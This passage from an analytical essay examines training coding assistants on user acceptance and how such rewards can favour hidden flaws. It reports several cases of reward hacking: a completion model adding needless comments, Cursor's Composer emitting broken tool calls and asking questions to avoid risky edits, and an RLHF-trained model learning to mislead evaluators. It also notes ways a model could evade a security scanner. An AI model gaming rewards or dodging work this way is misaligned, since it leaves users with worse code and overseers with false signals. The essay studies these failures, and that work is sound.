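The update makes B more likely and A less likely. Nobody had to label B as better, and the calculation would be the same if B contained a bug that developers hadn't noticed.

After the update, these records are out of date because they describe a model that showed A half the time. The new model may also produce a suggestion C that no developer has seen. The formula gives the right direction only if the actions come from the model being updated, so Cursor has to release each new version to users and collect their reactions before it can take the next step. This process took between 1.5 and 2 hours when Jackson and colleagues wrote.

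The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both are relative changes over the same number of opportunities, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). A filter that hid only suggestions developers would reject would have produced nearly the same figures. For example, if developers accept 30 of 100 suggestions, hiding 21 of the ones they would reject leaves 30 accepted out of 79. This raises the acceptance rate from 30% to 38%, a relative increase of 27%.

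These two numbers mostly reflect Cursor's stated goal of fewer distracting suggestions. The model may also have written better suggestions, but the numbers can't show that.

A weakness of the simplified reward is that an accepted bracket earns as much as an accepted function. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to move to another place in the code and suggest more there. Jackson and colleagues don't give the formula.

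### Short suggestions and unnecessary comments

Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2022 that cutting each suggestion in half and showing the halves one after the other would probably raise the acceptance rate without helping anyone.

Suppose a tool shows 100 suggestions and developers accept 30, a rate of 30%. If the tool instead showed only the first half of each suggestion, developers might again accept 30. If it then showed the second halves of those 30 and developers accepted them all, it would record 60 acceptances from 130 suggestions. The acceptance rate would rise to 46%, although developers would have the same code and would have pressed Tab twice as often.

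GitHub later described a similar problem with Copilot in *The road to better completions*. The company originally optimized for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It added other targets, including *accepted-and-retained characters*, which counts how much accepted text stays in the code. A newer model scored 20% higher on this measure and had a 12% higher acceptance rate.

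Counting characters removes the advantage of splitting a suggestion in two, because both halves together contain the same text, but it creates an incentive to write more. GitHub had a similar problem when it trained a completion model with reinforcement learning. An early version favoured longer completions too strongly and added too many comments, which are notes for readers that don't affect what the program does. GitHub calls this *reward hacking*, meaning the model raised its reward in a way the designers didn't want.

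A completion with an unnecessary comment might look like this:

```python
# Add tax to the subtotal to get the total price
total = subtotal * (1 + tax_rate)
```

The comment more than doubles the number of characters and adds no information. It also can't break the program, so a developer has little reason to reject the suggestion or delete the comment later. GitHub responded by penalising unnecessary comments.

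GitHub says that its reinforcement learning rewarded quality (code that compiles and follows the project's style), relevance to the surrounding code, and helpfulness. It doesn't say that acceptance, or retained characters, was the reward. The episode shows that a model can exploit a reward for useful completions by making them longer, but not what a pure acceptance reward would have done.

For next edit suggestions, GitHub says the reward came from a large reasoning model that graded each suggestion against written criteria, including whether the change was correct and easy to read on screen. Staff regularly looked for new kinds of unhelpful edits and updated the criteria. Grading with a model let GitHub train on code for which it had no record of what a developer did next.

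JetBrains also used a language model as a judge when training its Mellum model. After an earlier stage of training, Mellum still wrote wordy code and sometimes filled an empty function with a placeholder that only raises an error. Pavlichenko and colleagues generated several completions for the same piece of code, had the judge score them, and trained Mellum to prefer the good ones. They then used acceptance rate to check how the completion service performed with real users.

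Both companies used a grading model to shape the generated code, then tested the result by whether developers accepted it. Crude tricks for winning acceptance are less likely to work this way, since the grader can penalise a suggestion that developers would accept. But the outcome then depends on the grader, which can miss problems too.

### Training an agent on live use

An acceptance reward is harder to define for a coding agent, which may edit many files before anyone looks at them. In March 2026, Cursor described training its own agent model, Composer, on what users did after receiving the model's work.

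Most of Composer's training takes place elsewhere. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training on large amounts of text and code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the reinforcement learning closely imitates the real Cursor environment. A simulation can reproduce a user's computer fairly well, but a model can sometimes still detect that it is fake, as Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

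It is much harder to simulate the person giving the instructions. That is the main argument for live training made by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model.
2. It converts the users' reactions into rewards and updates the model.
3. It runs the new version on a set of tests to check that nothing has become much worse.
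4. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

A training round takes about five hours, so the data come from the current model or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy even then, and that training needs large batches of data. Older data would make training harder and increase the risk of reinforcing a habit past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often after live training, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses were 10.3% faster. The gains are small, and Cursor doesn't say how long an edit had to last to count as persisting or how uncertain the figures are. Persistence is also an imperfect sign of quality, as the studies of merged code found.

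The live training produced two cases of reward hacking. Both resemble the choice in Tab's reward between showing a suggestion and showing nothing. As an invented example, suppose the agent earns 1 if the user is satisfied with its work and −1 if not. On a hard task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns −0.6 on average, so the agent scores higher by doing anything that earns zero.

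Composer first avoided the penalty by misusing tool calls, the commands that let an agent read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so when Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, those examples didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and treating them as failures.

In the other case, Composer asked users questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. Asking is sometimes right when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer asked, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, though it doesn't explain how.

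Tab's developers deliberately set the reward for doing nothing to zero, because an unwanted completion interrupts someone who is already writing the code. A zero reward can usefully train Tab to hold back, but it can also train an agent to avoid work when a user has asked it to fix a bug.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to the reward formula may have a loophole. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where it just earns the model a higher score, because real users are trying to finish their work and will object. They say each attempted hack becomes "a bug report" that helps Cursor improve the training.

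This argument is reasonable for failures that users can see, since someone who asks for a change and gets a third question in a row will complain or leave. But the two examples support it less well than Cursor suggests. In both, the reward improved while the work got worse, so users' reactions had not been enough to prevent the problem. Cursor says it caught the drop in editing through its own monitoring, which would also have been possible in a simulation.

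The argument also holds only if the reward captures what users want, a condition Jackson and colleagues state themselves. Users can react only to what they notice, so code with a hidden security flaw or a hard-to-maintain design may earn the same reward as good code.

Cursor also uses code persistence outside training, when it tests changes to the software around its agent. It compares the changes by "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's proposed code that remains after fixed periods. This measure is closer to retention than to acceptance, and it falls when users approve code and then have to repair it.

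In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributed the model's improvement to more training, more complex simulated tasks and new learning methods. Cursor said it had also worked on how the model communicates and how much effort it spends on a task, qualities it said existing benchmarks don't measure well. Training with live users had not replaced training on simulated tasks.

Longer tasks will change the feedback that agents learn from. In March, users usually reacted to an edit suggested by Composer within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. But one judgment would have to cover everything the agent did in those hours, and a satisfied user might not have read most of the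 code.

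## What a reward for acceptance leaves out

The case against training a model on acceptance is a short argument:

1. Developers often can't see a flaw in the code they accept.
2. Training makes a model produce more of whatever developers accept.
3. Training on acceptance therefore doesn't discourage flaws that developers can't see, and it increases them if flawed code is easier to accept.

The evidence for the first step is good, and the second describes what reinforcement learning is meant to do. But these premises alone support only the first half of the conclusion. Whether training increases hidden flaws depends on whether flawed code is easier to accept, and there is little direct evidence on that.

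### Whether developers can see the flaws

The experiments on assistants found that developers often rate vulnerable code as secure. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, tested their judgement more directly. They showed 18 developers pairs of programs in which one was known to be better, and three developers judged each pair. In the 207 security pairs, one program had a vulnerability that a scanner had found, and the other was a version that GPT-4o had repaired. The researchers gave language models the same pairs:

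| Quality compared | Developers' accuracy | Best general-purpose model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 68.9% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Security | 59.7% | 99.5% |

Guessing would score 50%, and each tie earned half a mark. The developers usually didn't notice the difference in security, and called 73.9% of the security pairs equally secure. They chose the secure program in about 23% of pairs and the vulnerable one in about 3%.

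These conditions were favourable because the developers knew they were comparing security, could see both versions and spent about nine minutes on each pair. They rated their confidence as high or very high every time. A developer deciding whether to press Tab sees one version for a few seconds and isn't asked about security.

The correctness result is more encouraging, and suggests that acceptance does discourage many functional faults.

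### What training on acceptance favours

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, came close to testing acceptance as a reward. They built a model that predicts acceptance, using 168,807 Copilot suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. They then took correct solutions to 164 Python exercises, cut each off at every possible point, and checked which fragment the model ranked highest.

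Ideally, the top-ranked fragment would have been the whole solution. When the prompt already contained at least one line of the solution, the top-ranked fragment ended within the first fifth of the code for more than 60 exercises. For at least 40, it was a single token. This bias toward short fragments didn't appear when the prompt contained only a description of the task.

A tool that chose its suggestions by predicted acceptance might therefore show many fragments. However, Mozannar and colleagues didn't train a code model this way, and their predictor may have learned the preference because Copilot tends to show short suggestions. A fragment can also be the first line of a correct solution, so the result is evidence of a bias towards short code but not of a bias towards bad code.

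Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing. In *Reading Between the Lines*, which studied 21 programmers, adding information about the programmer's activity raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 61.9% to 83.6%. A developer who is thinking about something else may reject good code. This makes acceptance a noisy reward, but noise mainly slows training. A company with hundreds of millions of requests a day can still detect even a slight preference for one kind of code.

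### Indifference to flaws and preference for them

If developers accept insecure and secure suggestions equally often in the same situation, a reward for acceptance neither favours nor penalises insecure code. It favours insecure code if they accept the insecure suggestions more often.

Suppose a fraction F of the suggestions a model might show are flawed. In a simple form of training, each update multiplies a suggestion's probability by e^(η × reward), where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. With the simplified reward that Jackson and colleagues describe for Cursor Tab, one update changes the flawed share by approximately:

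change in F = η × F × (1 − F) × (acceptance rate of flawed code − acceptance rate of sound code)

If developers accept flawed and unflawed code equally often, the last term is zero and training does not change the flawed share on average. If they accept flawed code more often, the share grows with every update. If they accept it less often, training makes the model safer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a similar problem in chat models that agree with users too readily, and gives conditions linking people's preferences to later drift in a model's behaviour.

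Indifference isn't harmless, because an indifferent reward does nothing to preserve secure habits from earlier training.

Showing that acceptance favours insecure code would require evidence that flawed suggestions are accepted more often than sound ones *for the same request*, which the studies of merged code don't provide. Merged and rejected security-related pull requests from agents were about equally likely to have a new scanner finding. Because they were attempts at different tasks, the similar rates don't establish that acceptance is unrelated to security.

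A better test would generate several suggestions for each request, show one at random, and check all of them for flaws. The analysis shouldn't be limited to comparing suggestions of equal length, since users may accept flawed code because it is shorter. Detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 50% and 55% would take about 1,560 flawed and 1,560 sound suggestions. That is a tiny sample for a company like Cursor, which already tries different suggestions at random during training and records how users respond.

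A reward for acceptance could favor either secure or insecure code. Secure code often needs extra lines to check inputs or handle errors, which makes it slower to read and perhaps less appealing. But the fix for SQL injection in `find_user` adds almost no code. And when the developers in Liu and colleagues' study did notice a difference in security, they nearly always chose the safer program.

### An example where the reward favours flawed code

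Suppose Tab can complete a function in two ways. The short version leaves out some checks, and the longer one includes them. All the numbers here are invented, except for the rewards, which are 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection:

| | Short version | Longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 60% | 50% |
| Chance of containing a flaw | 40% | 5% |
| Average reward | 0.35 | 0.25 |
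| Accepted flaws per 100 shown | 24 | 2.5 |

Training favours the short version because its reward is 0.35 instead of 0.25. If the model begins by showing each version half the time and ends by always showing the short one, acceptance rises from 55% to 60%, and accepted flaws rise from about 13 to 24 per 100 suggestions. A company that tracked only acceptance would conclude that the model had improved.

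The example assumes that developers never notice the flaws, so they accept flawed and sound copies of each version equally often. They prefer short code, which in this example is flawed more often. A reward for acceptance can therefore favour insecure code even when developers have no preference for it.

Subtracting a penalty c for each accepted flaw could correct this. The short version would then earn 0.35 − 0.24c on average, and the longer one 0.25 − 0.025c. The longer version earns more when:

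0.25 − 0.025c > 0.35 − 0.24c, so c > 0.10 / 0.215 ≈ 0.47

This requires finding every accepted flaw. If a scanner finds only half of them, the penalty has to be above 0.93, and if it finds only a tenth, above 4.7.

When the penalty is large, false alarms sharply reduce the reward for sound code. Suppose the scanner finds 10% of the flaws and also wrongly flags 10% of the sound code. The penalty would have to be above 10 to favour the longer version, but at that level both versions would earn less than showing nothing, so the model would learn to do that. A penalty of any size also fails to discourage flaws that the scanner never finds.

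### An experiment with imitated approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment to a full test of the argument. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The experiment measured whether programs were correct but not whether they were secure, and its reward only imitated human approval.

In a pilot study, people usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore gave the model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem, and 0 if it didn't. The problems had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. The reward imitated human judgements reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's judgements.

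The researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small code model, on this reward. Ten university students experienced in Python then judged the programs it wrote for 250 problems before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know which programs came from the trained model.

| | Before training | After training |
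|---|---|---|
| Students' judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs that students judged correct | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after the model's training, but the share that were correct barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

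Incorrect programs from the original model typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, some incorrect programs passed all three to five tests the student wrote. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex logic. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

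This could happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Its reward trained out the errors that easy tests catch and left the ones that people tended to miss. A reward for acceptance could likewise leave errors that people miss in code that looks right and works on the first try.

Later work casts doubt on a second experiment in the paper, in which the model answered questions about long stories. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the paper's code and tried to repeat this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the model awarding the rewards was never given the stories. When they used a newer model, the full stories and revised prompts, training raised accuracy above 70% and the reward hacking disappeared.

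The programming experiment had a milder version of this problem. According to *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result, and they didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues replied that many training systems truncate text and that real evaluators often lack the time to check a long source.

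The programming result is still useful evidence that a reward based on shallow checks can make errors harder to find. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the estimate comes from ten students and one small model. Chandna and colleagues also accept the general risk, noting that production systems have learned to mislead people when companies optimised for user feedback. Such feedback is more like acceptance than paid evaluators' judgements are.

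No public study appears to have tested whether training on acceptance makes a model's code less secure or harder to maintain. An experiment could compare the same model before and after such training, using security tests and later maintenance tasks. Cursor could run this experiment on Tab, but its published results for Tab's live training cover only the number of suggestions and their acceptance rate.

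### Feedback in an hour, faults after months

Cursor usually learns how a user reacted to one of Composer's edits within an hour, but many faults take much longer to appear. The last column below assumes that Cursor releases a new version of Composer every five hours, the fastest rate that Jackson and colleagues report:

| Evidence about the code | Time after writing or merging | New Composer versions by then |
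|---|---|---|
| User's reaction to an edit | Up to about an hour | 0 |
| Churn, by GitClear's definition | 2 weeks | 67 |
| Confirmed fixes in *Who Finishes the Job?* | Up to 30 days | 144 |
| Bug fixes in Xia and Miller's study | Up to 180 days | 864 |

Even six months is too short for some faults, since a vulnerability can remain until an attacker finds it.

By the time a fault appears, the model that wrote the code is many versions out of date. Standard policy-gradient training needs data from the current model. Engineers can adjust old data by weighting each example according to how much more or less likely the new model is to produce it than the old one was, but these weights quickly become extreme. If the new model is 5% more likely to choose each token in a 100-token suggestion, the weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. A few old examples could then dominate an update.

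Companies could instead train a second model on the old records to predict which code will need a fix, and use its predictions as an immediate reward. This would remove the delay, but the predictor would learn from records that omit the faults nobody had found. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the hindsight that people would have later, which also avoids the wait but can penalise only the consequences included in the simulation.

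Late evidence can also be used to check training without being part of the reward. If two models write code for similar users during the same month, a company can compare the bug fixes to each model's code six months later. This would be too slow to guide each update, but it could show that a long series of apparent improvements had made the code worse.

### Adding other signals to the reward

Each of the main alternatives to acceptance catches different problems, and a model could exploit each in a different way:

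| Signal | What it can catch | When it arrives | How a model could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer retention | Faults that someone finds and removes | Weeks or months | By writing code that nobody revisits |
| Tests | Wrong behaviour in the tested cases | Seconds to hours | By handling only those cases |
| Security scanner | Flaws that match known patterns | Seconds to minutes | By writing the same flaw in a form the rules miss |
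| Duplication penalty | Repeated lines or blocks | Seconds, or longer for a whole project | By varying each copy slightly |
| Model grader | Unclear or unnecessary code and familiar flaws | Seconds | By making faulty code look convincing |

*Longer retention* helps only if developers find the flaws. Suppose Cursor counted code removed within six months as rejected. The reward for that code would fall from 0.75 to −0.25, a penalty of 1 for each flaw found and removed. In the example with the short and longer versions, this penalty would favour the longer version only if developers found and removed more than 47% of the accepted flaws within six months.

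Companies often use far shorter windows. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report from teams at Microsoft, counts accepted characters that remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes. These counts can reveal suggestions that developers accept but quickly delete. The teams use them to decide whether a new model is good enough to release. None of the key measures they list for live tests covers vulnerabilities or later bug fixes.

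*Tests* have the best experimental support. When Wen and colleagues trained their model on the full set of tests instead of the two easiest, it produced more correct programs, and its wrong programs misled evaluators far less often. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and recommends making test results the main reward wherever the code can run.

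Completion tools often can't test their suggestions, because an unfinished function won't run. GitHub says in its account of the completion model that it can at least check whether a suggestion stops the surrounding code from compiling, and that it plans to refine its rewards for successful builds and tests. Endor Labs' benchmark showed that ordinary tests also miss many security flaws. Tests written for particular vulnerabilities can catch them, but someone has to know which vulnerabilities to test for.

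Security scanners check for flaws directly, and some researchers already use security rewards in training. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) sets the reward using a model that checks code for vulnerabilities. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) assigns rewards to individual tokens, which can direct the correction to the part of the program that caused the problem. It evaluates mainly C and C++ code, by both scanning and running it.

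Evaluation should use a separate check because a model trained against one scanner can learn its gaps. If the scanner reads one file at a time, the model could move the unsafe part of `find_user` into another file, which would remove the warnings but leave the SQL injection. Masud and colleagues note that work on vulnerabilities often lacks a reliable way to confirm security by running the program, which makes this kind of evasion harder to detect.

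*Duplication penalties* could discourage an assistant from pasting code the project already has. Microsoft's rules for Copilot's edits cover duplicated code, but because they define a well-formed edit, they probably catch repetition within or near a suggestion more reliably than copies elsewhere in the project. The teams also found that penalising every minor defect during training could make the model worse. Penalising all duplication could also discourage useful repetition in tests or lead the model to combine functions that only look alike.

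Other measures of maintainability have similar problems. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that splits code into artificially small functions to improve its complexity score. Cursor rewards Composer 2 for correctness, succinctness and following software engineering principles during its simulated training. Succinctness should discourage copied code, but it could also discourage the extra checks that made the longer version safer in the earlier example. Cursor saw the model begin to leave long passages of its reasoning in comments, a different side effect. It monitors training for such habits and sometimes adds rewards to correct them.

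*Model graders* can assess qualities that are hard to express as rules. In Liu and colleagues' study, seven of the ten larger models scored above 90% on the security pairs, far better than the developers. But a scanner had already found the flaws in the vulnerable programs, and another language model had written the repairs, so the task may have been unusually easy for a model. The graders did worse than the developers on correctness, although these were 2024 models and current ones are probably better.

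Graders can be misled too. Adding comments to the programs made two specially trained graders less accurate at judging correctness, by about four and six percentage points. Liu and colleagues suggest that comments can make faulty code look good. A model trained against such a grader could learn to add persuasive comments, as GitHub's completion model learned to add unnecessary ones.

A grader can also bring acceptance back into the reward. Microsoft's teams adjusted their main grader's instructions over 24 rounds, using records of which suggestions developers accepted or rejected. On the suggestions used for this adjustment, the grader wrongly failed 8.4% fewer and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer. This makes it a better guide to what developers want, but if they accepted a vulnerable suggestion, passing it counts as correct. Adjusting a grader this way could teach it to overlook the flaws that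 developers missed.

In the same project, the main grader applied 14 criteria but didn't reliably detect when the model inserted code in the wrong place. The teams added a second grader for that fault alone, and a suggestion that failed it received a reward of zero whatever the main grader's result. They didn't measure the second grader's effect separately. A security check could work in the same way, so that a suggestion with a known vulnerability would receive no reward, however popular it was.

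The reward given to a failed suggestion matters, though. In Tab's simplified reward, the model earns zero for showing nothing. If a scanner gave every flagged suggestion a reward of zero, it would have to find more than 78% of the flaws before the longer version earned more than the short one. Treating flagged suggestions as rejections, with a reward of −0.25, would lower that threshold to 47%.
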